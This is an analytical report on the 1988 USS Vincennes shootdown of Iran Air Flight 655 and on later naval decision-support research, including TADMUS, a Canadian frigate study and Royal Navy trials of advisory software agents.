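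An operator can generally select a symbol to see details such as its track number, track quality and reporting unit. This takes only a few seconds, but with several hundred tracks on the screen, operators will check few of them.

Rejected alternatives are harder to recover. A multiple-hypothesis tracker keeps them in memory for a while, so a designer could have it flag a track whenever the two best matchings are close in probability. In the example, a joint calculation gives odds of about five to one for the right matching, which might well deserve a flag. Too many flags would teach crews to ignore them, and a flag would not catch a heading error, where the software gives a wrong matching high odds. A nearest-neighbour tracker has no alternatives to flag, because it keeps one echo and releases the other. In the example, the only remaining sign of that choice is a new, unlabelled track at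 20.6 km, which is the airliner.

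## USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew thought they were firing at an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner accurately from take-off until the missiles hit it.

Most of the evidence comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added their own conclusions. Fogarty had the ship's data tapes, which recorded each track's position, height and speed second by second, and most operators' button presses. He served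 on Crist's staff, so his judgments of people deserve more caution than the tapes do. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, held a separate inquiry. Its conclusions, reprinted in *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989), describe the airliner's crew as properly qualified and report no sign that they were unfit to fly.

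### From take-off to launch

The US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war. In late June Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield, and intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. At 10:13 Iranian time on 3 July, Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery opened fire on Iranian gunboats, including a group that had shot at Vincennes's helicopter. The 20-minute gun battle spanned Flight 655's entire time in the air.

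Flight 655 took off at 10:17, 27 minutes late. Vincennes's radar detected it almost at once, 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet. An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders required for every track that began in Iran. The identification supervisor looked through the airline schedules at his console. At 10:19 the ship began to call the aircraft on the military distress frequency, and at 10:20 on the civil one.

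At about 10:20 the identification supervisor announced an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Another operator then typed "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol on the large screens. A minute later the officer who advised the captain on air threats told the task force commander in Bahrain that an F-14 was closing, and that Vincennes meant to fire at 20 nautical miles unless it turned away. The commander agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He couldn't check the identification because his flagship's data link wasn't working. At about the same time an officer in the combat information centre (CIC) jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

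Rogers let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point without firing, because his electronic warfare operators had detected no fighter radar. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed with a round in the barrel, and the ship had been turning hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turns knocked books and loose equipment off the consoles. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, the tactical information coordinator began reporting over an internal voice circuit that it was descending. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and hit the airliner 21 seconds after that, 8 nautical miles away.

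### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

| | Aegis tapes | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Height at launch | 12,950 feet, climbing | Mostly 7,000 to 8,000 feet, descending |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | 445 to 450 knots |
| IFF replies | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Path | Inside the airway, about 3.4 nautical miles from its centreline | Veering from the airway into an attack position |

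The airliner never descended before the missiles hit it. The tapes show it climbing through 2,500 feet at a range of 44 nautical miles, 7,000 feet at 29, 10,000 feet at 20 and 12,370 feet at 12. The crew's successive radio warnings to the aircraft gave its altitude as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet, all matching the tapes. In the last warning, seconds before launch, the operator correctly gave its speed as 385 knots.

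Several of the crew nevertheless remembered 7,800 feet, and that altitude appears in the ship's written report after the engagement. Fogarty traced the air controller supervisor's memory to a reading 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the wreck was falling through that altitude. The others may have seen the same reading or picked up the figure from each other afterwards.

Flight 655's speed was poor evidence of whether it was an airliner or a fighter. According to Department of Defense figures, an Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots and cruised at 450 to 460, while Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400 knots and reached 500 to 550 in interceptions. The flight's true speed was slightly fast for a climbing airliner and ordinary for a patrolling fighter. The mistaken speed would have been normal for an airliner in cruise, and was alarming mainly because the aircraft was also thought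 to be diving.

The crew's version also became the first public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's early statements with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the aircraft was outside its air corridor and diving at more than 500 miles per hour, close to the 445 knots in the ship's report.

### The IFF reply

Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment, so Flight 655 could not have sent the Mode II reply that led the Vincennes crew to identify it as an F-14.

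The Aegis system on Vincennes automatically sent IFF queries to nearby aircraft once a minute and attached the replies to tracks. For Flight 655, it recorded only Mode III code 6760. The identification supervisor could also query aircraft manually with a separate unit, the remote control indicator. The unit displayed replies from within a range gate, a band of distance that the operator set, and did not always match them to a track.

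The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved towards the ship, but the gate stayed over the airfield because an operator had to move it by hand. At 300 knots an aircraft covers 7.5 nautical miles in 90 seconds. By then the unit could display a reply from the airfield while the supervisor was looking at the airliner's track.

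A transponder on the ground so far away would normally be below the ship's horizon. But that morning, a layer of air up to about 485 feet above the sea was bending radio waves along the surface and carrying them much further than usual, an effect called ducting.

Fogarty accepted this explanation of the error but was less certain which aircraft had replied. He wrote that it could have been a military transport, an F-4 or an F-14 parked at Bandar Abbas.

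Crowe did not think the mistake was critical. He argued that an attacker can send a civil code or none, and that the track would still have been "assumed hostile" without the F-14 report. He described the rules fairly but underrated the effect of the F-14 identification in practice. The task force commander relied on it when he agreed to the engagement, and the tactical information coordinator stopped treating the aircraft's identity as an open question.

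### Height and the airway on the screens

The captain and his main advisers sat before four large screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed every track's position, with a line for its course and speed, but could not show altitude in real time. To find a track's altitude, an officer had to select the track and read the number on the character read-out, a smaller display at his own console that also listed the track number, identity, grid position, course, speed, IFF replies, bearing and range.

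A single altitude reading does not show whether an aircraft is climbing. An officer who read 11,000 feet had to remember an earlier reading or wait for the next, and be sure that both belonged to the same track, which is harder in combat than in a quiet room. Rogers, who was using his screen and console to follow the gunboats, did not try. He told investigators that he left the read-out to operators who were better trained to use it.

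The screens also made the airliner appear off course. The airway was 20 nautical miles wide, but the air adviser's screen showed it as a single line, slightly west of the true centreline. Rogers had seen airliners keep close to the centre, so he took the aircraft's offset as evidence that it was not an airliner, although it was well inside the airway.

The Department of Defense report documents that the large screens did not show altitude, and both Fogarty and Crowe wanted it added. Crowe also asked for the screens to show whether a contact was "ascending" or "descending". Later writers on interface design concluded that the display was a cause of the shootdown, but neither Fogarty nor Crowe called it one.

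### The number 4474

Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474. A minute later USS Sides, a frigate about 18 nautical miles away, reported the same aircraft over the Link 11 data link as track 4131. Vincennes's software correctly treated the two tracks as one aircraft, adopted Sides's number and sent the other ships a message to drop 4474.

At 10:21 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and used track number 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. During the next minute an operator aboard Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds. His read-out would have shown an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots between 11,000 and 12,000 feet. Forty seconds later the number disappeared from the ship's system.

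Fogarty's timeline includes all this, but he did not treat it as a cause. He rejected a possible "track crossover" because 4131 had never belonged to two aircraft at once. That finding does not address whether the reuse of 4474 contributed. Later analysts used that reuse to explain the false reports. In their account, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, and an operator read out the data for the distant aircraft, which was descending.

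Some evidence supports this account, although Fogarty does not mention it. Someone looked at 4474, and its speed of 448 knots is very close to the 445 to 450 knots that the crew remembered. Several operators also placed the descent at the point when the airliner was about 20 miles away, which was during that same minute. But the tapes do not show who asked for the number or what anyone did with the answer, and a single reading above 11,000 feet does not explain the figure of 7,800 feet. The number was also gone by about 10:23:45, when Rogers began receiving reports of descent, and the tactical information coordinator, who made those reports, remembered the change to 4131. The reused number may well explain the false speed and some early confusion about height, but probably not the final reports.

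### Stress and expectation

Because the testimony differed so much from the tapes, Fogarty asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived in Bahrain after the formal hearings had closed. Based on their advice, he suggested that the tactical information coordinator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he already believed. The report calls this "scenario fulfillment". Someone who is sure that an F-14 is attacking expects it to dive and accelerate, and so perceives it doing both.

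The coordinator's behaviour fits the theory. He had no doubt that the aircraft was an F-14. He thought the anti-air warfare coordinator was weak and inexperienced, and began to act as leader himself. He told investigators that he used every gap on the voice circuit to remind the captain's group about the aircraft, in case the gunboats made them forget it. By the end he was reportedly shouting. The errors about height, speed and path also fit the theory, because they all made the aircraft look more dangerous.

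But the theory can explain almost any error in the expected direction after the fact, and the specialists said only that it "could" apply. It also doesn't explain why several crew members remembered the airliner's civil code as 6675 instead of 6760, a mistake that didn't make the aircraft seem more threatening. The shared wrong digits suggest that the crew's memories were not independent. Crowe also doubted the independence of the three others who supported the coordinator's report of a descent.

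Fogarty also raised a simpler possibility, that the coordinator may have read out only ranges, which listeners took for altitudes, or may have confused the two numbers himself. The coordinator recalled reporting once a mile after 11 miles, so "eleven, ten, nine" could have sounded like 11,000, 10,000 and 9,000 feet. Crist described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, the rate this confusion would produce. Stress would make such a mistake more likely, but it could happen without anyone distorting the evidence to fit a story.

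Interface design explains the IFF error better than stress does, since the gate would have misled a calm operator too. For the altitude error, interface design mainly explains why nobody corrected the false report. Crist pointed out that a glance at the read-out in front of the air adviser would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The adviser said he had no reason to doubt people he had found reliable before. The investigation faulted an officer for inadequately verifying what he passed to the captain, and the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identified him as Commander Lustig.

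The organisation of the CIC made that check less likely. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to the seat beside him and left a less experienced officer as anti-air warfare coordinator. The officer beside Rogers also had to report by radio to the task force on both the air and surface battles, which left him less time to assess the track. The coordinator repeatedly pressed "engage" before selecting a weapon, as the system required. Too many people were using the voice circuit, and the crew had to switch between two circuits as the sound degraded. A 1992 thesis on the shootdown, held by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, examines such organisational and contextual factors as an alternative to the focus on stress.

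### The captain, and the view from USS Sides

Sides was tracking the same airliner. The ship's captain judged the aircraft no threat because its course would not bring it close to Sides, it was emitting no fighter radar, F-14s had little capability against ships, and earlier flights had behaved the same way. He noted that it was at 11,000 feet and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft. Two of his crew read a civil IFF code and identified the aircraft as a regular airline flight. They recalled telling the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Another man aboard described growing excitement and yelling in the ship's CIC about a commercial aircraft.

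This is good evidence that the available data supported a correct identification, but weaker evidence that Rogers should have reached the same judgement, because the aircraft was crossing Sides's position but flying straight towards Vincennes, and Sides was not fighting gunboats. Sides's crew also aimed a fire-control radar at the aircraft and issued one of the last warnings, but they don't seem to have told Vincennes that they thought it was an airliner.

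David Carlson, who commanded Sides, blamed the shootdown on Rogers's aggressiveness in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* in 1989. Vincennes had entered Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle, and Iran argued before the International Court of Justice that the airliner was in Iranian airspace when the missiles hit it. Fogarty found that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly. Crowe went further and held Iran principally responsible, because it had started the surface fight and let an airliner fly into it.

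Rogers's readiness to pursue the boats helps explain why he was close to the airway and had so little attention to spare for the air picture, but it does not explain the false IFF reply or the imagined dive. He also held fire at 20 miles, after he had permission to shoot, which counts against the idea that he simply wanted a target. When he did fire, he thought the ship was already within range of an air-launched missile and that its defences would become less effective inside 10 miles.

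It is uncertain whether accurate reports would have stopped Rogers from firing. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied solely on the data in his combat system. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought that report was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles could still attack and this one had not answered the ship's warnings.

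Flight 655's failure to answer the warnings was weak evidence that it was hostile. The task force had itself briefed arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency. The warnings on the civil frequency did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with air traffic control to be listening. Vincennes could not easily ask the controllers about the aircraft, because it kept its only suitable radio on the civil distress frequency and retuning could take more than an hour.

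### Why this was not plain automation bias

The automated track showed an aircraft climbing steadily with a civil code, but the crew disregarded it and followed spoken reports instead. This was therefore not a typical error of commission, and more reliance on the automation would probably have helped.

The identification supervisor's mistake comes closest to the usual pattern because he trusted a machine's reading. But he, not Aegis, linked that reading to the airliner, and the unit's design made it easy to link them wrongly.

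The display then made the mistake more credible. Once an operator had typed "F-14" beside the track, anyone who looked at the large screen saw the correct position with the wrong name. Crist described the result as a "positive, authoritative identification", although it rested on one reply that never reappeared. The screen apparently did not show that the position came from radar and the name from a colleague.

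Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after he first became aware of a threat, and only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report that the aircraft was descending. That was too little time to investigate the aircraft's identity but enough to read its altitude. The crew had the evidence to check the report, but they had no reason to doubt one another.

### What the Navy recommended

Fogarty asked the Navy to consider changing the large screens to show altitude, and to find a way to make the IFF gate follow the selected track. Crowe, who had watched a partial reconstruction on an Aegis mock-up, added that a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest without looking back and forth between displays. But he maintained that Aegis had worked as designed, and that identifying an aircraft's type still required human judgement.

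The training recommendations addressed a gap in the ship's preparation. In an exercise off the Philippines that May, the Vincennes crew had picked out 17 attacking aircraft among other traffic, but mainly by using Mode IV, the encrypted IFF reply, which does not help distinguish an airliner from an enemy fighter. Fogarty wanted missile exercises in which some target drones flew like airliners and sent the matching codes, or in which aircraft playing the enemy posed as airliners. He also recommended a fleet-wide guide to identifying aircraft in crowded skies, better training for IFF operators, and a study of stress in modern warships, which the Navy soon took up in its TADMUS research programme. Vincennes was to strengthen its anti-air warfare coordinator's position and relieve the senior air adviser of his radio duties.

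His superiors did not accept all of his proposals. The Department of Defense report includes a new wording for radio warnings that would have given the aircraft's Mode III code and its position relative to a landmark, so that a pilot could tell the warning was meant for him. Crist rejected it because he considered the existing revised warning adequate. He did order a correction to the rule under which Flight 655 had been labelled an assumed enemy before anyone had identified it.

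## Decision aids tested on naval crews, from TADMUS to the Royal Navy's trials

The stress study that followed the Vincennes investigation became Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which the Office of Naval Research sponsored through much of the 1990s. Johnston and Paris, of the Navy's training laboratory in Orlando, traced the programme to Vincennes and to the earlier attack on the frigate USS Stark. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Stark's crew made the opposite mistake from Vincennes's crew and never fired at the aircraft or the missiles. An aid that only made crews slower to shoot would not have helped Stark, though it might have saved Flight 655.

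TADMUS had a training branch and a display branch. Johnston and Paris report that experiments showed better performance after training in handling stress, leading a team and thinking critically. The display branch, at a Navy laboratory in San Diego, built a prototype decision support system for the captain and the tactical action officer of a single ship defending itself against aircraft in crowded coastal waters.

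The San Diego researchers began by recording the errors experienced teams made in a simulator. Susan Hutchins and Jens Kowalski described the simulator in 1993; it had six workstations and imitated an Aegis combat information centre (CIC). Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that officers confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, or attached an event to the wrong track. Some kept their first assessment of a track regardless of later information, and some judged a track by old intelligence or by what other aircraft had done. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison add in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that most of the errors were omissions, such as failing to take a defensive measure or a step that the rules of engagement required.

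Several of these errors, which other crews made in a laboratory, resemble the ones made aboard Vincennes, so it is hard to blame the shootdown mainly on one crew's weaknesses.

### How the designers thought experts decide

The prototype drew on two psychological accounts of expert decisions. Gary Klein, who had studied fire commanders, found that they seldom compared options. A commander recognised a familiar kind of fire, thought of the action that usually suited it, and carried it out unless he foresaw it failing. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found that jurors arranged the evidence into a story and chose the verdict that best fitted the story. People seem to reason this way when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory and no familiar pattern fits.

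Morrison and colleagues cite an analysis of how Aegis officers made decisions in the combat information centre (CIC). When the officers were working out what a track was, 87% of their exchanges of information involved matching its features to something they had seen before, and 12% involved building a story to explain it. When they chose what to do, they recognised an applicable tactic from the rules of engagement 94% of the time.

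The designers concluded that displays should suit the way officers already think. This is sensible if the alternative is a method that nobody will use under pressure, but the percentages only measure how often officers match patterns, not whether they match them correctly. The Vincennes crew also matched what they saw to a pattern, an attacking fighter, and a display that only made matching faster could have led them to the same mistake sooner. The designers partly recognised this, because they designed one module to slow officers down.

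### The prototype, module by module

The prototype had six modules and ran on a personal computer beside the ship's ordinary displays. The upper half of its screen was for deciding quickly whether to shoot at one selected track, and the lower half was for closer analysis and for watching the other tracks.

The track summary showed the selected track's bearing, range, course, speed and altitude, labeled and in aligned columns, along with the software's assessment of whether the track was a threat. In the revised version, DSS-2, the designers added an arrow showing whether the track was climbing, level or descending, which was close to what Admiral Crowe had asked for after the shootdown.

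The track history module plotted altitude against range, so an officer could see the aircraft's path from the side. It also showed the aircraft's maximum weapon-release range and the area the ship's own weapons covered. Officers therefore did not have to remember earlier altitudes, which Hutchins and colleagues thought useful because short-term memory gets worse under stress. This module was also the closest to Klein's theory, because an officer who has watched many aircraft should recognise the shape of an attack or of an airliner's climb.

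To help prevent omissions, the response manager listed the actions that the ship's orders prescribed for this kind of track, such as warning it, illuminating it with radar or launching decoys. Each action had a horizontal bar on a range scale, running from the earliest point at which the action would be effective to the latest. A pointer moved along the scale as the aircraft approached, and colours distinguished completed actions from remaining ones. The scale lined up with that of the track history above it, so the officer could look straight down from the aircraft's behaviour to the ship's prescribed response.

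The "basis for assessment" module drew on Pennington and Hastie's work with jurors. It listed the evidence for and against the hypothesis that a track was a threat, along with the assumptions an officer would have to accept, such as that the aircraft was carrying a weapon. The officer could then switch to the hypothesis that the track was harmless and see the same data rearranged. Hutchins and colleagues hoped this would counter the tendency to settle on an early explanation and stop looking for others. The listed assumptions also gave officers something to check, for example by sending a friendly aircraft to see whether the unknown one was armed.

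A fifth module compared eight features of the track with typical values for threats and non-threats, and marked each with a coloured square to show a fit, a misfit or an unknown. If the officer moved the cursor over the square for radar emissions, the display might show that the signal came from a Cyrano IV radar, which belongs to an F-1 fighter that can carry Exocet missiles. Normally the officer would have had to ask the electronic warfare operator for this information. Although the module seemed perfectly suited to pattern matching, officers did not like it much or use it as intended, and the designers dropped it from DSS-2. This was possibly because the module did the matching for officers, whereas the track history let them do it themselves by eye.

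The last module ranked tracks by priority and showed each track's next due action and latest alert. It was there because teams in the earlier tests had sometimes overlooked an important aircraft while dealing with another. DSS-2 replaced the list with a row of buttons across the bottom of the screens, with the most urgent track on the left, so that officers would notice a change of order. Alerts showed their age in minutes instead of the clock time, so the officer did not have to calculate it.

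Morrison and colleagues wanted the software to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers, and said that it should not filter or extensively process data. The display only partly followed this principle. Officers could call up the raw data on any track, but the software also labelled each track a threat or a non-threat and set its position in the queue. Officers who tried the prototype asked to be able to override both the label and the position.

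### Eight teams and 32 runs

The main test used eight expert Navy teams, each centred on a captain and a tactical action officer. Every team ran four scenarios in the simulator, two with only its usual displays and two with the prototype added. The researchers varied the order of scenarios and displays between teams so that practice would not favour one condition. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions in which many tracks appeared in a short time, and a good number were highly ambiguous. Each team trained on both display arrangements and completed two practice runs.

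| Measure | Result when the prototype was available |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts that the team named when asked | More, early and midway through a scenario; no difference late |
| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | More |
| Warnings to threats, and illumination with radar | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Fewer |
| Share of talk that concerned critical contacts | Slightly higher, but not significantly |
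| Officers' rating of usefulness | 5.97 out of 7 |
| Officers' rating of ease of use | 4.16 out of 5 |

The researchers stopped at set times to ask each team which tracks were most critical, and scored the answers against those of five independent experts. The early improvement is probably the most valuable result, because a team that picks out the right aircraft sooner has more ways of dealing with it. By the end of a scenario, the dangerous tracks may have been obvious on any display.

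The result for warnings is harder to interpret. Morrison and colleagues had predicted that better-informed teams would take defensive steps earlier and provocative ones later. They found no difference in warnings and illuminations, and reported several experts' view that a captain with a good picture may see no need to provoke an aircraft. This may be true, but more warnings could also have counted as a success, so the measure is weak evidence either way.

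The finding on speech is statistically weak. For exchanges of sensor data, Morrison and colleagues give a test statistic of 2.16, and the usual two-sided threshold is about 2.13. Their calculation also implies 16 pairs of observations from only eight teams, and observations from the same team are not fully independent. The overall amount of talk clarifying earlier messages did not change, but its subjects did. Teams needed less clarification about an aircraft's speed, altitude or emissions, and perhaps slightly more about which track an order referred to. The researchers thought officers with the prototype had become more precise about track numbers and so noticed when someone else was vague, which would be a real gain.

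Observers recorded once a minute whether each officer was attending to the prototype, and on average officers were doing so 66% of the time. Captains tended to use it to follow a track's behaviour and see which actions were still due, while tactical action officers tended to use it to read off numbers. Both mostly used the upper half of the screen. They rated the text-heavy modules less easy to use, but thought the "basis for assessment" module helped substantially when the data conflicted and there was time to read it.

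These are good results for a prototype that the officers had only just learned to use. The researchers lacked the resources to test the modules separately, so it is unclear which ones helped. The altitude plot could have produced most of the benefit and the list of evidence none, or the reverse.

Morrison and colleagues also do not report how many neutral or friendly aircraft teams engaged by mistake, with or without the prototype, although such an error had prompted the programme. Officers rated the basis for assessment display highly for avoiding these engagements, but their ratings do not show how they acted when using it. Prompter defence is the improvement Stark needed, but the designers' expectation that the prototype would also have protected an airliner remains unconfirmed. It is plausible, because a plot of Flight 655's steady climb would have contradicted the reports that it was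 diving.

The data were also limited because the simulator's scenario generator fed tracks straight into the prototype, so the evidence always belonged to the right aircraft unless a scenario writer had arranged otherwise. A real tracker can attach one aircraft's echoes or identification friend or foe (IFF) reply to another's track. The list of evidence would then show the wrong reply as a reason to think the track hostile, with nothing to distinguish it from correct evidence.

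It is not clear how much of this work reached ships. In 1996 Morrison and colleagues were still testing DSS-2 ashore and working on integrating it with shipboard computers. Hutchins and colleagues planned to combine the display with training in critical thinking, using a modified basis for assessment to give trainees practice and feedback. Neither group names a ship that carried the system. The papers show that the display helped experienced officers in the laboratory, but moving it to a working warship is a large step because it must then take its data from real sensors.

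### The Canadian frigate study

Researchers at Canada's defence research establishment at Valcartier came to the same problem after several years of work on algorithms that would fuse sensor data, maintain the tactical picture and respond to threats while the operator mostly monitored. In *Results of an Investigation of Concepts for Developing Computer-Based Decision Support*, Chalmers (1998) acknowledged that this work had not considered the operator's role in detail. He set out ideas for a system to support the operations room team of a Halifax-class frigate, in which the captain normally delegates control to an operations room officer.

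Chalmers contrasted two ways of aiding that team. A prosthetic aid makes up for a human deficiency. It works out the answer, and the person supplies any data it lacks and then accepts or rejects the result. When the aid is a tool, the person does the reasoning and uses the software for particular jobs. The contrast goes back to the 1980s, when Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and David Woods watched technicians diagnose faulty equipment with an expert system. Its designers had assumed that the technician would only gather data for it. That worked badly because the system's knowledge base often didn't cover the fault, and the technician then had to understand the problem well enough to take over.

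The same weakness would matter more on a frigate, where Chalmers expected crews to meet situations that neither the designer nor doctrine had foreseen. He wanted software that helped operators follow recommended procedures but still allowed them to improvise, and he proposed several modes for choosing how much authority to give the system. For example, an operator might let the software handle routine tracks but take back one that looked odd.

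TADMUS was closer to a working tool but narrower in scope. It gave two officers a better view without changing how work was divided, while Chalmers treated that division as something the crew could change during a mission. A drawback of this flexibility is that the crew must always know which mode they are in. His study proposed concepts to inform the frigates' mid-life upgrade but did not test them with a crew. Its claims about better performance therefore rest on psychological arguments, with less evidence than even the small American experiment provided.

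### British aids against live missiles

The Royal Navy tested two decision aids at sea in May 2021, during the multinational exercise Formidable Shield off Scotland. STARTLE, from the British company Roke, monitored the air picture and gave the operations room alerts and recommendations about possible threats. The technology company CGI led the development of SYCOIEA, which advised which weapon to use against each threat. The Ministry of Defence said the trial involved HMS Lancaster and HMS Dragon and was the navy's first use of artificial intelligence at sea against live missiles.

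A sailor aboard Lancaster said he had identified missile threats faster than usual and faster than the rest of the operations room. This is encouraging, but it is one user's impression, and the press announcement that quoted him gave no figures for missed threats, false alarms or time saved. A live firing tests whether the software works with real radar data and at a real missile's speed, which TADMUS never did. It is a poor test of whether a crew will hold fire when it should, because everyone at a missile range expects missiles and safety rules keep airliners away.

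Cooke and Tate (2023), in *Intelligent Ship Phase 2*, describe SYCOIEA as a research demonstrator. It judges whether tracks are threats and generates courses of action, which the operator can accept or veto depending on the automation mode. These modes are levels 5 and 6 on the automation scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. The difference matters most when a busy operator does nothing, because the software then goes ahead only in the veto mode. A crew that forgot which mode was on could lose a ship or shoot down an airliner. Cooke and Tate quote the project's aim of supporting operators "with the expectation that decision making is improved", but their report includes no test of that expectation for SYCOIEA by itself.

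### When several programs advise one crew

SYCOIEA was also part of Intelligent Ship, a larger experiment at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the British defence ministry's research agency. The project connected programs from different suppliers, which it called agents, through a common network and had a small crew work with them. One agent proposed courses that obeyed the collision rules, another managed the engines and power, and a third set priorities for repairing damage. Others broke orders into tasks, predicted an opponent's next move, or warned when events departed from the plan and drafted a new one.

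Dstl's military advisers, all experienced officers, served as the crew, playing the captain, the air warfare officer, the principal warfare officer, the officer of the watch and the marine engineer. In the scenario, a hostile state was blockading a busy strait, represented by the English Channel, and their ship had to scout ahead of a British carrier group. The advisers made the decisions after receiving the software's recommendations, although some of the agents were originally fully automatic and only later got a screen for a human user.

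In the last of four evaluations in the project's second phase, Cooke and Tate compared two arrangements over five runs. In one, each agent worked as a separate aid and the officers carried information from one agent to another. In the other, the agents exchanged data directly. The researchers recorded screens and voices, and the officers filled in questionnaires on workload, situation awareness and trust after each episode.

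When the agents exchanged data, the officers felt less rushed and possibly less mentally strained. They also generally talked less. But during planning and the approach to the strait, they reported poorer awareness of the situation, and they became less inclined to trust the software.

Cooke and Tate call these results only indicative. There were few officers, they never swapped roles, and they had little time to learn the programs. The networked runs also came first, so the officers knew the events better when they later worked with separate aids. This familiarity could explain why their awareness seemed better in the later runs. It less easily explains why the networked runs felt less rushed, since practice should have made the later runs feel easier. The saving in effort is therefore somewhat more believable than the loss of awareness.

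The loss would not be surprising, though, because an officer who is given a plan has to learn separately why the ship is going where it is going, instead of learning it while working out the plan. Cooke and Tate suggest this explanation. TADMUS had counted less talk as an advantage, and Hutchins and colleagues describe a captain who heard an order to warn an aircraft, glanced at the track history and saw the reason without asking. This works if the reason is on the screen, but in the earlier Intelligent Ship evaluations it often wasn't, and officers checked by voice that the software was doing what they had asked. CGI built a monitoring display to fix this, but the servers couldn't run it alongside the agents during the final evaluation.

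The project had promised agents that could disagree, but it only partly tested this, because most areas had just one agent. The main exception was navigation, where several programs advised on the ship's course. For instance, SYCOIEA might call for a turn so that a weapon could bear on its target, while the navigation agent called for a course that kept clear of a tanker. Another program, CIAO, learned by trial and error to arbitrate between conflicting advice and recommended a course to the officer.

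Disagreements like this are about aims. Both agents can be right about where the tanker and the missile are, and somebody has to choose which matters more. But if two agents disagreed about whether a track was an airliner, their disagreement would be evidence that the identity was uncertain. An arbitrator that displayed only the more probable answer would remove the officer's best reason to check. The officer would need to see the less probable answer too, at least when the two were close.

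Tate and Cooke's *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2* reviewed the whole project in 2024, after a third phase that had concentrated on air defence. The designers now started from the tasks and worked out which people and agents they needed, without assuming that the navy's existing posts would stay. They proposed several arbitrators at different levels, with one at the top to manage the others, and said that all of them should resolve conflicts in an explainable way. They considered fixed rules, optimisation, trial-and-error learning and Bayesian methods, which combine prior beliefs with new data. Fixed rules are the easiest to explain, but the people who write them have to foresee the conflict.

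The review also reports that officers' trust and awareness suffered when they could not tell whether an agent had failed to find a course of action or was still calculating, because the screen showed a blank space in both cases. Separate messages for "no answer" and "still working" would take almost no effort to add, and the distinction would matter a good deal during a missile attack.

Tate and Cooke give no measured comparison between the third-phase design and an ordinary operations room. Cooke and Tate had already explained that one would be impractical because it would compare immature software and barely trained users with mature systems and crews who knew them well. The experiments also used clean simulation output rather than realistic data. The project demonstrated that a crew can work with many connected programs at once, but it did not establish that such a crew makes better decisions.

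### Give the answer, or show the evidence

All these projects had to choose how to balance recommendations and evidence in what they showed the officer. The main argument for recommendations is that they save time. A radar 25 metres above the sea first detects a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 30 km away. The missile arrives 100 seconds later at 300 metres per second, or 33 seconds later at 900. An officer who spends 20 seconds reading reasons for and against has used up a fifth of the time in the slower case and well over half in the faster one. A ranked answer also helps with omissions, the most common error in the early TADMUS tests, because it shows the officer actions they may have forgotten.

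Hutchins and colleagues argued instead for status displays, which present the situation and so the reasons for acting, over command displays, which give the user an instruction. An officer about to fire wants to check the reasons anyway. If the display gives only the command, the officer has to work out the facts behind it, which may use up the time saved. Officers who had tried early versions of the prototype said they wanted to see the raw data before deciding to engage.

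Neither argument holds in every case, and the consequences of a mistake seem to matter more than the style of display. A crew can reasonably act on a ranked answer that recommends launching a decoy without much checking, because a mistake only wastes a decoy. Wrongly firing a missile at an aircraft may kill people who had nothing to do with the fight, so the crew should use whatever seconds are available to check the evidence.

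The form of the evidence also affects how quickly officers can check it. The TADMUS officers could see an aircraft's climb at a glance on a plot, but might not have time to read a written list of reasons. Much of the apparent trade-off between speed and checking comes from the time it takes to read text. The response manager avoided some of this reading by putting a recommended action and the range that justified it on the same line.

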